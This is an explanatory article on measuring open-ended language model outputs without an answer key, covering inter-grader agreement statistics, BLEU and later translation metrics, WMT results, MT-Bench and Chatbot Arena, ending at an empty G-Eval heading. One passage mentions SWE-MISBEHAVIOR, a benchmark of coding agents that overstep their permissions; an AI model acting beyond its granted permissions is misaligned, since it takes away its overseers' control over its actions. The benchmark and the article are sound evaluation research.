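# Evaluating open-ended language model outputs when there is no answer key

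## Tasks with no answer key, and how agreement between graders is measured

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request, and evaluating one means measuring how good its replies are. This is easy for requests such as school mathematics problems, which each have one final answer. A program can compare the model's answers with an answer key and report the share that match, which is called exact-match accuracy. Much of what people ask for has no answer key, including advice, summaries, essays and design work. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020), a survey of the field, calls human assessment the gold standard for almost all text generation. Human assessment is slow and expensive, especially where the task needs an expert, so researchers look for a cheaper measurement to use in its place, called a proxy. A proxy's quality depends on how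 closely it agrees with experts, and that agreement is easy to overstate.

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. One good reply starts with the risk of bleeding, mentions paracetamol as the usual alternative and sends the patient to a pharmacist. Another good reply starts by asking what else the patient takes. The two may not share a sentence, so requiring an exact match with one reference answer would mark at least one of them wrong. Graders can still use a checklist to see whether a reply warns about bleeding. But a reply can contain the warning and fail the patient anyway, for instance by putting it near the end of a long answer or by scaring the patient into stopping warfarin.

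In a randomised UK trial, models did well on the checkable part of medical advice, naming a relevant condition, but did not help people do the same. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, wrote ten medical scenarios and gave them to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old models. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The trial's 1,298 participants then tackled the scenarios, either with one of these models or, in the control group, with whatever they would use at home. Participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. Those using a model often left out symptoms and often passed over its correct suggestions.

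### Open-ended tasks and non-verifiable tasks

A task is open-ended if many different outputs would be acceptable. It is non-verifiable if no program, proof or answer key can mark an output right or wrong. Tasks are often both, but an open-ended task can be verifiable. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes one example, FrontierCS, a collection of more than 100 computer-science problems. None of the problems has a known best solution, but a program scores every proposed solution from 0 to 100.

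*Good Benchmarks* (2026) considers a task description precise enough if two experts who read it would write checking programs that accept the same solutions. It rejects requests like "make this game more fun" because grading them is subjective. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) likewise ties non-verifiable tasks to subjective criteria such as beauty or creativity. That is a little too narrow, because it leaves out tasks like the warfarin question. Whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding is a factual question, but no program can decide whether the reply as a whole is good. If tasks like this count as non-verifiable, it is easy to believe the claim in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) that programs cannot check the vast majority of real-world tasks.

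Many requests mix the two kinds of requirement. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models separately on format constraints that a program can check, such as using a keyword a set number of times, and on other instructions, such as keeping up the persona of a tour guide. A language model had to grade most of the other instructions. The models met 37.5% of the format constraints and 90.6% of the other instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the format constraints and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the other instructions, so an evaluator who tested only what a program can check would have picked Gemini and missed Claude's lead on the rest.

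### Who grades, and how

An expert label is a grade or preference from someone qualified in the task's field, such as a pharmacist for the warfarin question. Crowd raters are people researchers recruit online, often for pay, who usually need no qualification beyond knowing the language. Users are the people who wanted the output. Each group can assess different things. The patient knows whether the reply was clear but probably not whether it was safe. Celikyilmaz and colleagues add that a rater who is paid to finish a batch of tasks may want different qualities in a text than the person who will use it.

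Any of these graders can score one output alone (pointwise grading) or choose the better of two (pairwise grading). Pairwise grading is often easier to do consistently, but it doesn't show whether either output was good enough to use.

Researchers have measured the quality of open-ended outputs in six main ways:

- A program counts the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference answer, one that a person wrote or approved, as the translation score BLEU does.
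- Members of the public compare pairs of outputs and vote, and the votes produce a ranking of models.
- An LLM judge, meaning a language model with instructions to grade, scores or compares the outputs.
- Experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good output, and a model applies it.
- Experts compare outputs blind, without knowing which came from a model and which from a person.
- Researchers use signals that need no expert labels, such as whether a model gives the same answer twice or whether several models agree.

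### Agreement on single outputs

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be misleading because graders who pass nearly everything will agree on most outputs regardless of quality. In the invented table below, an expert and an LLM judge each grade 200 replies and pass 90% of them.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 165 | 15 | 180 |
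| Expert fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 170 replies, or 85%, which sounds respectable. Now suppose the judge's verdicts had nothing to do with the replies. Both graders would pass the same reply 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and fail the same reply 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders have filled:

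κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The table shows the problem, which is that the judge failed only five of the 20 replies that the expert failed.

The same 85% agreement can give a much higher kappa. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. They also agree on 85%, but one calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so they would agree on only 52% by chance, and kappa is 0.69. Vanbelle and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement separately for each label. The obstetricians agree on 80% of abnormal verdicts and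 88% of normal ones. In the drug example, the figures are 25% for fails and 92% for passes. Machine-learning papers call the average of the two labels' figures macro-F1.

The value of kappa depends on how chance agreement is defined. Cohen's version calculates it from each grader's own pass rate. Another version assumes that each grader passes outputs at random half the time, and it gives 0.70 for the table above instead of 0.17. The choice hardly matters for the obstetricians, because their labels are fairly balanced. A paper that reports "kappa" for a test that most outputs pass should state which version it used.

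When one label is very rare, kappa can also be near zero for a decent judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, compared LLM judges with human annotators. Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on file-reading violations, but about zero on two kinds of violation that almost never occurred. Raw agreement on those two kinds was high, but a few disagreements over the rare positive cases were enough to lower kappa to about zero. Such a result suggests that the sample had too few violations to test the judge.

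Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared raw agreement with kappa in *Reliability without Validity*, using 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of model replies with human preferences. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, and they warn that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably does not explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.70 if there were only two equally common verdicts, and their raw figure leaves out pairs that the human graders called ties.

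Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two graders, and to cases where not everyone grades every output. It works from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It can also weight disagreements by their size. On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 is a small disagreement and a 1 against a 5 is a large one, but plain kappa counts both equally.

For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for their rank order. Both run from −1 to 1. Neither requires the scores to be equal, so a judge that marks every essay two points below the expert still has a perfect correlation. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used correlation only as a first filter. Of 54 LLM judges, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with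 human scores, and 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that Spearman has a further problem with coarse scales, because if 100 outputs share five possible grades, most of the ranks are ties.

### Grading outputs and ranking models

People who run evaluations often care more about which model is better than about any single output. Item-level agreement is how well graders agree on single outputs, while system-level agreement is how well they agree on the ranking of models. A judge can be good at one and poor at the other. In the next invented example, an expert and two judges grade 100 outputs from each of three models.

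| Model | Expert passes | Noisy judge passes | Noisy judge's errors | Partial judge passes | Partial judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 62 | 30 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 54 | 30 | 85 | 25 |
| C | 40 | 46 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

The noisy judge misgrades 90 of the 300 outputs but still ranks the models correctly, because its errors fall evenly on all three. Those errors shrink the 20-point gaps between models to 8 points, so an evaluator would need more outputs to be sure of the order. The partial judge misgrades only 25 outputs but ranks the wrong model first, because all 25 are bad outputs from model B that it passes. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) also point out in *JuStRank* that the spread of a judge's errors across models affects its ranking. They compared 48 judge set-ups by how well each ranked 63 systems, and found that the better graders of single responses were not always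 the better rankers.

A judge that agrees only moderately with people on single answers can still rank models almost exactly as people do. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 11 LLM judges and two simple text-matching programs mark nine models' answers to trivia questions. Mistral 7B and a program that looked for the reference answer inside the reply both agreed only moderately with people on single answers, but their rankings of the nine models had Spearman correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking. Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a strict teacher who marks everyone down without changing the order of the class. Trivia was an easy setting, though, because reference answers were available and the models ranged in ability from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo.

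Recent results on harder material conflict. Xu and colleagues had three LLM judges grade the same responses on the semantic instructions in ComplexIF. Each pair of judges agreed on 94–96% of items, but kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64 because about 90% of items passed. The judges still ranked the 14 models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested a preregistered prediction that rankings would be similarly stable, and it failed. Five judges re-graded 4,000 pairs of responses that users of the public voting site Chatbot Arena had already voted on. The median kappa between judges and votes was 0.22. Han and Kim compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.89, with 2 of the 36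 model pairs in opposite orders, down to 0.17, with 15.

Xu and colleagues compared judges with one another, but judges that share a bias will agree on a ranking that people would reject. Han and Kim compared judges with people, but each pair had only one user's vote, so some of the disagreement must come from careless or eccentric votes. The lowest-ranked judge in their study, GPT-6 Luna, favoured Anthropic's models much more than the human voters did. It is an example of the partial judge in the table, and grading more outputs would not have removed its bias.

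### Human agreement as a yardstick

If two pharmacists agree on 75% of replies, it makes little sense to require a judge to agree with one of them on 95%. Researchers therefore measure how often two qualified people give the same verdict, called human-human agreement, and check whether the judge comes close to it. In a typical case, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled a sample of model outputs. Pairs of experts reached kappas between 0.62 and 0.88 on whether a model had merely recalled a known law, and the judge reached 0.77 against the experts' combined label. The paper presents this as support for letting the judge grade the rest.

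A judge's measured agreement with humans depends heavily on which humans it has to match. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median raw agreement of 0.83 between judges and experts across 13 studies. In one study, a judge scored 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority of the experts.

Even a fair comparison can make the judge look better than it is, because disagreement among the humans lowers the score it has to match. Elangovan and colleagues showed this on a task where five people had decided whether one sentence follows from another. Over all items, the humans' alpha with one another was 0.70 and the judge's alpha with their majority label was 0.72, which looks like human-level grading. They then split the items by how far the humans had agreed. On the most contested items, 16% of the total, the judge scored 0.37 and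 the humans 0.04. On the 58% of items where all five people had agreed, the judge scored 0.83. The humans' score on those items is 1.00 by construction, so the size of the gap means little, but the judge still got some clear cases wrong, which the overall figure had hidden. Reporting the judge's agreement separately for items on which the experts were unanimous reveals such errors and takes little extra work.

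People's errors also tend to be random and cancel out over many outputs, while a model's errors tend to repeat. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each gave almost the same verdicts every time they graded the same material, and both markedly favoured responses because of their position on the page. Researchers can use a sample of expert labels to measure a consistent error like this and correct for it statistically, but a kappa close to the human figure does not rule it out.

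Experts can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Two pharmacists who learned the same outdated guidance on warfarin will give the same answer, and so will a model trained on the same textbooks.

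## Machine translation: why word overlap with a reference fails

Most sentences have many good translations, so exact matching fails here too. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced a program that gives partial credit. It counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a professional's reference translation and turns the counts into a score from 0 to 1. BLEU became the standard measure in machine translation, and researchers have checked it against human ratings ever since.

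### How BLEU works

An n-gram is a run of n words: a unigram is one word, a bigram two. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each n, usually from 1 to 4, count the n-grams in the translation that also occur in the reference, and divide by the total number of n-grams in the translation. The result is the n-gram precision, pₙ. An n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this clipping, the output "the the the" would have perfect unigram precision against any reference containing "the".
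2. Take the geometric mean of the precisions. If one of them is zero, the mean is zero too.
3. Multiply by a brevity penalty (BP), because a very short output can have perfect precision. The penalty is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the translation.

With equal weight on each n, the whole formula is:

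BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose the reference is "the patient should stop taking the drug". The table shows scores for four translations, computed from unigrams and bigrams only (N = 2).

| Translation | Unigrams matched | Bigrams matched | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the patient should keep taking the drug | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.76 |
| she ought to come off the medicine | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
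| taking the drug keep the patient should | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.76 |
| the patient should | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.26 |

The first translation could kill the patient, but it scores 0.76 because only one word differs from the reference. The second is correct but scores 0. The third rearranges pieces of the first without breaking any of the matching bigrams. The fourth has perfect precision, so only the brevity penalty lowers its score.

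Adding references solves half of this problem. If a second translator had written "she needs to come off the medicine", the correct translation would also score 0.76. But the dangerous translation would still score 0.76, because extra references can't remove its existing matches.

With the usual N = 4, even the dangerous translation scores 0, because changing the middle word of a seven-word sentence changes all four of its 4-grams. Scores for single sentences are therefore erratic. Papineni and colleagues avoided this by adding up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, and they intended the result to be a score for a translation system.

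### Why researchers trusted it

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on five sets of Chinese-to-English translations, three by commercial programs and two by people. Two groups of ten judges rated the translations. BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of judges who knew only English and 0.96 with those of bilingual judges. BLEU also cost almost nothing to run, so a developer could test a change to a system without hiring judges.

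Five points are not many, and they ranged from weak programs to human translators, so almost any sensible measure would have done well on them. The result also depends on BLEU's errors affecting all systems equally, as the noisy judge's errors did in the earlier example. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) showed in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that they do not. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems, the entry that human raters ranked first was only sixth by BLEU. BLEU also underrated Systran, a system built on hand-written rules, compared with statistical systems that had learned their phrasing from existing translations.

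A correlation can also look high because of one very bad system. Suppose human raters give four systems 70, 72, 74 and 76 points, and their BLEU scores, out of 100, are 31, 33, 30 and 32. The Pearson correlation is 0, so BLEU is no help in choosing between them. Now add a fifth system with 40 points from the raters and a BLEU score of 15. The correlation rises to 0.98, although BLEU is still no help in choosing between the four good ones. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that outliers like this had inflated the reported correlations of BLEU and other metrics in data from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation.

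Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human ratings from 34 papers. Reiter concludes that BLEU is good enough for developers to check progress on a translation system, but that there is too little support for using it on single texts, on tasks other than translation, or as the main evidence for a scientific claim.

### Dialogue, where good replies share few words

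A reply in a conversation can vary much more than a translation, which is limited by its source sentence, yet by 2016 researchers were also using BLEU to evaluate chatbots. In an example from Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, one speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but they share no words and mean opposite things, so even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would give the model's reply a low score.

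Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from chat channels where people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: one that a person wrote for it, three from different dialogue models and one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed poorly with the others and calculated the Spearman correlation between each metric and the remaining human ratings.

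| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU with N = 2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU with N = 4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

No metric had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings on the Ubuntu data. Even the 0.36 on Twitter fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the" before scoring. The bottom row is a demanding standard because averaging over a dozen people removes much of the noise in individual ratings, but the random replies should have made the task easier for the metrics.

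The study measured how well the metrics agreed with human judgments of single replies, so it does not rule out that the metrics could rank models correctly. But it does show that a clear ranking can be misleading. The embedding metrics separated some models by wide, statistically significant margins on the Ubuntu data, where their scores had no detectable relation to human judgments.

### What later metrics repair

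ROUGE (Lin, 2004) is a family of overlap scores for summaries. BLEU measures how much of the output appears in the reference, while the basic versions of ROUGE measure how much of the reference appears in the output, so a summary that leaves things out loses points. ROUGE-L, the version in the table, is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It does not fix the problem in the drug example, where "keep taking" scores 0.86 and the correct paraphrase scores 0.14. Another overlap score, chrF, compares runs of characters instead of words, so the right word with a different ending loses fewer points.

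BERTScore addresses paraphrase by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. The program pairs each word of the output with the most similar word in the reference, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two average similarities. "Medicine" therefore gets most of the credit that "drug" would get. But "keep" and "stop" also occur in similar sentences, and the other six words still match, so the dangerous translation would probably score well too.

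Researchers can instead train a metric on human ratings, so it can learn that one reversed verb matters more than six matching words. COMET uses the source text, the translation and the reference to predict the rating a person would give. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe several such metrics. MetricX-25, a newer one, is a language model fine-tuned on ratings from 2015 to 2023. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, needs no reference. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, note that trained metrics often match human judgments better than word overlap does, but perform poorly on languages and kinds of text missing from their training data.

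Trained metrics are also easy to exploit. A developer can generate many candidate translations and keep the one the metric scores highest, which raises the score even if the translation is no better. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that do this, and states that the official ranking would be based on human evaluation.

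### Professional translators against crowd workers

A metric trained or tested on human ratings can only be as good as those ratings. Freitag, Foster and colleagues checked the ratings themselves in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). They asked professional translators to mark every error made by the top systems from WMT's 2020 competition for English to German and Chinese to English, with the whole document in view. In this method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), translators label each error by type and severity instead of choosing an overall grade. A formula then deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error. "Keep taking the drug" would lose 5 points, and the correct paraphrase would lose none.

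The professionals ranked the systems in a substantially different order from WMT's crowd workers. They also clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, which the crowd ratings had not shown. Some embedding-based metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did. A researcher who had tested those metrics against the crowd ratings would have counted some of their correct results as mistakes.

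Professionals don't agree closely on individual errors either. Almaghout and colleagues compared rounds of MQM marking on the same translations from WMT's 2023 data. They measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of each annotator's marks that the other also made. When any overlap between two marked passages counted as a match, F1 was 0.51 overall and 0.33 for minor errors. This disagreement matters more as translation systems improve, because the leading systems then differ mostly in minor errors.

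A simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), asks annotators to mark errors as minor or major and then set the overall score themselves on a slider from 0 to 100. WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025 and MQM for the other two.

### The 2025 results

Lavie and colleagues used these human scores to compare 48 automatic graders, from BLEU to general-purpose language models used as judges. The organisers had chosen source texts that were hard to translate, in long, paragraph-like segments, and about 20 systems translated them for each language pair. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

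| Grader | Type | Ranking systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with extended reasoning | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
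| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |

The first column of figures shows how well the grader and the human raters agree about which of two systems is better, allowing for how certain each verdict is. Guessing would give about 0.5. The second column shows how often the grader and the raters put two translations of the same segment in the same order, counting ties.

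GPT-4.1 was best at ranking systems but worse than BLEU on single segments, where it was also slightly behind a control metric (0.494) that scored translations without the source text or the reference. Lavie and colleagues do not settle on a cause. One possibility is that an LLM judge gives many translations the same round number, such as 85, so individual translations tie while the average scores for whole systems still differ. TASER-Ref, which uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3, did well on both measures, so not all LLM judges have this weakness.

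The organisers were surprised that word overlap did well, because trained metrics had beaten it in other recent years. They suggest that harder and longer texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages may all have contributed. Some translation systems had also optimised for the metrics, which explains part of the result. When Lavie and colleagues repeated the system ranking on a set of systems selected to deal with this, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU, which barely moved.

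BLEU was therefore still usable for ranking translation systems in 2025 if professionals had written a reference for every segment. It could not score two language pairs, English to Italian and English to Maasai, because they had no references. The best grader for those pairs was GEMBA-v2, an LLM judge built on GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 0.764 at ranking systems.

### LLM judges compared with a second annotator

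Almaghout and colleagues compared LLM judges against the level of agreement between human annotators on the 2025 data, where each translation had two sets of ESA scores. They gave four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) much the same instructions as the annotators. They then replaced one annotator at a time with a model and checked whether Krippendorff's alpha changed.

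The data covered 44 combinations of language pair and text type. The human annotators agreed with each other significantly better than they agreed with Gemini, the best of the four models, in 20 combinations, and significantly better than they agreed with GPT-OSS in 32. Depending on the model, the reverse was true in only 3 to 8. Almost every alpha, human or machine, was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026, and DeepSeek and Qwen ran with reasoning switched off, so newer judges may do better.

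The LLM judges failed most clearly on translations from English to Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in the wrong variety, Modern Standard Arabic, which is the formal written language. The human annotators and the LLM judges were both told to give such translations zero. The annotators did so very consistently (alpha above 0.90), but the judges gave the translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate. The judges' alpha with the annotators was negative. A good reference in Egyptian Arabic would share fewer words with these translations than with ones in the right variety, so word overlap might have caught an error that the LLM judges missed.

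Human scores were sometimes unreliable. In a separate set of MQM annotations for English to Hindi and English to Thai, agreement between two rounds of professional marking was around chance level or worse (an alpha near zero or below). Gemini agreed much more with one round than with the other, which suggests a problem with one of them. Almaghout and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to flag such cases for review.

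Asking an LLM judge to compare translations, instead of scoring them one at a time, may also help. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had models compare every candidate translation of a document with every other candidate and counted the wins. The resulting ranking matched the 2025 human scores substantially better than the ranking from any pointwise metric they tested, on about 200 documents each for English to Chinese and English to Russian. A possible explanation is that tied scores had limited the judges when they scored translations one at a time. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since 20 candidates make 190 pairs.

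### What changed in 2026

WMT repeated its comparison of graders in 2026 with 21 language pairs. Judging by the title of the organisers' paper, listed in the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26*, their main finding was that compact open models are competitive evaluators of translation quality. If so, a grader doesn't have to be one of the largest commercial models.

The references also changed. Professionals used to write them from scratch, but according to WMT (2026), the new ones were either machine translations corrected by people or generated automatically. This makes word overlap harder to trust, because a corrected reference keeps much of the draft's wording, so BLEU would favour the system that produced the draft and others that phrase things the same way.

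WMT also added the task of deciding whether a segment has no errors and can be sent out without a person checking it, which is closer to what a translation agency needs. A good ranking of systems does not help with that decision. In Almaghout and colleagues' analysis of the 2025 data, two annotators agreed on which segments were free of errors with an F1 of only 0.47, and the best of the four models reached 0.37 against the annotators.

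## Chat assistants: crowd votes and the first LLM judges

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT made reference answers even less useful, because people ask them for everything from tax advice to poems. Exams with an answer key did not measure much of what users wanted. The open model LLaMA-13B scored 47% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Vicuna-13B, a version trained further on conversations shared by ChatGPT users, scored only 52%, though it was much better at answering open questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two ways to measure the difference: a fixed set of questions with an LLM judge, and a public website where visitors vote.

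### MT-Bench and its judge

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up. For example, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

The main judge was GPT-4. Its prompt contained a question and two answers, labelled A and B, with instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. GPT-4 had to write a short comparison before choosing A, B or a tie. In a pointwise version, it scored each answer from 1 to 10 instead, which takes fewer judgments when there are many models to compare. On that scale, LLaMA-13B averaged 2.6 and Vicuna-13B averaged 6.4.

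GPT-4 was a poor judge of maths, even on problems it could solve. In one example, a shopper buys books that cost $280 in total. GPT-4 gave the right answer when asked directly, but as a judge it accepted an answer of $295 and repeated the wrong sum in its own working. Zheng and colleagues had it judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut this to 6. Giving it a solution it had written separately as a reference answer cut it to 3.

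### How closely GPT-4 agreed with people

Six models answered the questions, and 58 people compared pairs of answers. Zheng and colleagues call them experts, but most were graduate students, paid $20 for every 20 randomly chosen questions they judged. They were probably more careful than typical crowd raters, but a law student might have graded an answer about physics. The table shows how often two graders gave the same verdict.

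| Graders | First question, no ties | Follow-up, no ties | First question, with ties | Follow-up, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 85% | 66% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 82% | 63% | 67% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

The well-known 85% agreement figure leaves out every comparison that either grader called a tie. The researchers had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the verdict changed, so those pairs are excluded too. On the first questions, 859 of 1,343 comparisons remained. With ties included, GPT-4 and the human graders agreed on about two thirds of comparisons, roughly as often as two people did.

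GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, against 81% between people, doesn't show that it judged better than they did, as Zheng and colleagues explain. Suppose two people vote for A and one for B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes for A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that sides with the majority will therefore beat the human-human figure. Measured against the majority vote on first questions, without ties, GPT-4 scored 85% and a single person 90%, although the person's own vote was included in the majority vote.

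When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This may mean that the explanations contained points people had missed, or that they sounded right whether or not they were. A vote changed after reading GPT-4's explanation is no longer an independent check on GPT-4's judgment.

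Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the models, from about 70% for similar models to close to 100% for the most unequal pairs. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which often rambled, to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. An evaluator comparing two leading models of 2026 should expect agreement closer to 70%.

### Chatbot Arena and Bradley-Terry ratings

Chatbot Arena opened in spring 2023. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor can continue the conversation and then vote for either answer, declare a tie or reject both. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million.

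Counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the solution, a statistical model from 1952 called Bradley-Terry. It gives each language model a strength, ξ, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B. The best-fitting strengths make the formula equal 0.6, so ξ_A − ξ_B = ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Leaderboards usually multiply this difference by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to convert it to the chess rating scale, which puts A about 70 points above B. Only the difference is meaningful, so adding the same number to every rating changes nothing.

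With many models, a program finds the strengths that make all the recorded votes most likely. The formula can then predict results for pairs of models that no visitor has compared. If A's odds against B are 3 to 2 and B's odds against C are 2 to 1, A's predicted odds against C are 3 to 1. However, each model gets only one rating for all tasks, so a model that is excellent at poetry and poor at code can get the same rating as one that is average at both.

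The Arena originally used Elo ratings, which change after each game and so depend on the order of the games. That makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but many of the models on the site never change. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry because it gives better statistical estimates.

Rating gaps at the top are small. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's weekly summary, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520 for the week of 16–22 November 2026. With a 7-point gap, the leader should win about 51% of votes between the two, and distinguishing that from an even split would take roughly 10,000 direct votes. Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488 points, should still win 44% of its votes against the leader.

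### Crowd votes against careful graders

To check the crowd's votes, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to re-grade 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo had faced a weaker model. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They looked up the facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The paper calls them experts, but their expertise was mainly in checking the answers carefully.

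| Graders | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors and student 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors and student 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4 as judge and student 1 | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 as judge and student 2 | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| The two students | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between visitors and students to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. These misjudgments made the models look closer in quality than they were. GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama 2 in 81% of the visitors' votes, but in 89% and 87% of the students'. The visitors behaved like the noisy judge in the earlier example. GPT-4 as judge agreed with the students about as well as the visitors did, and cost much less than recruiting either group.

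### G-Eval: scores weighted by probability

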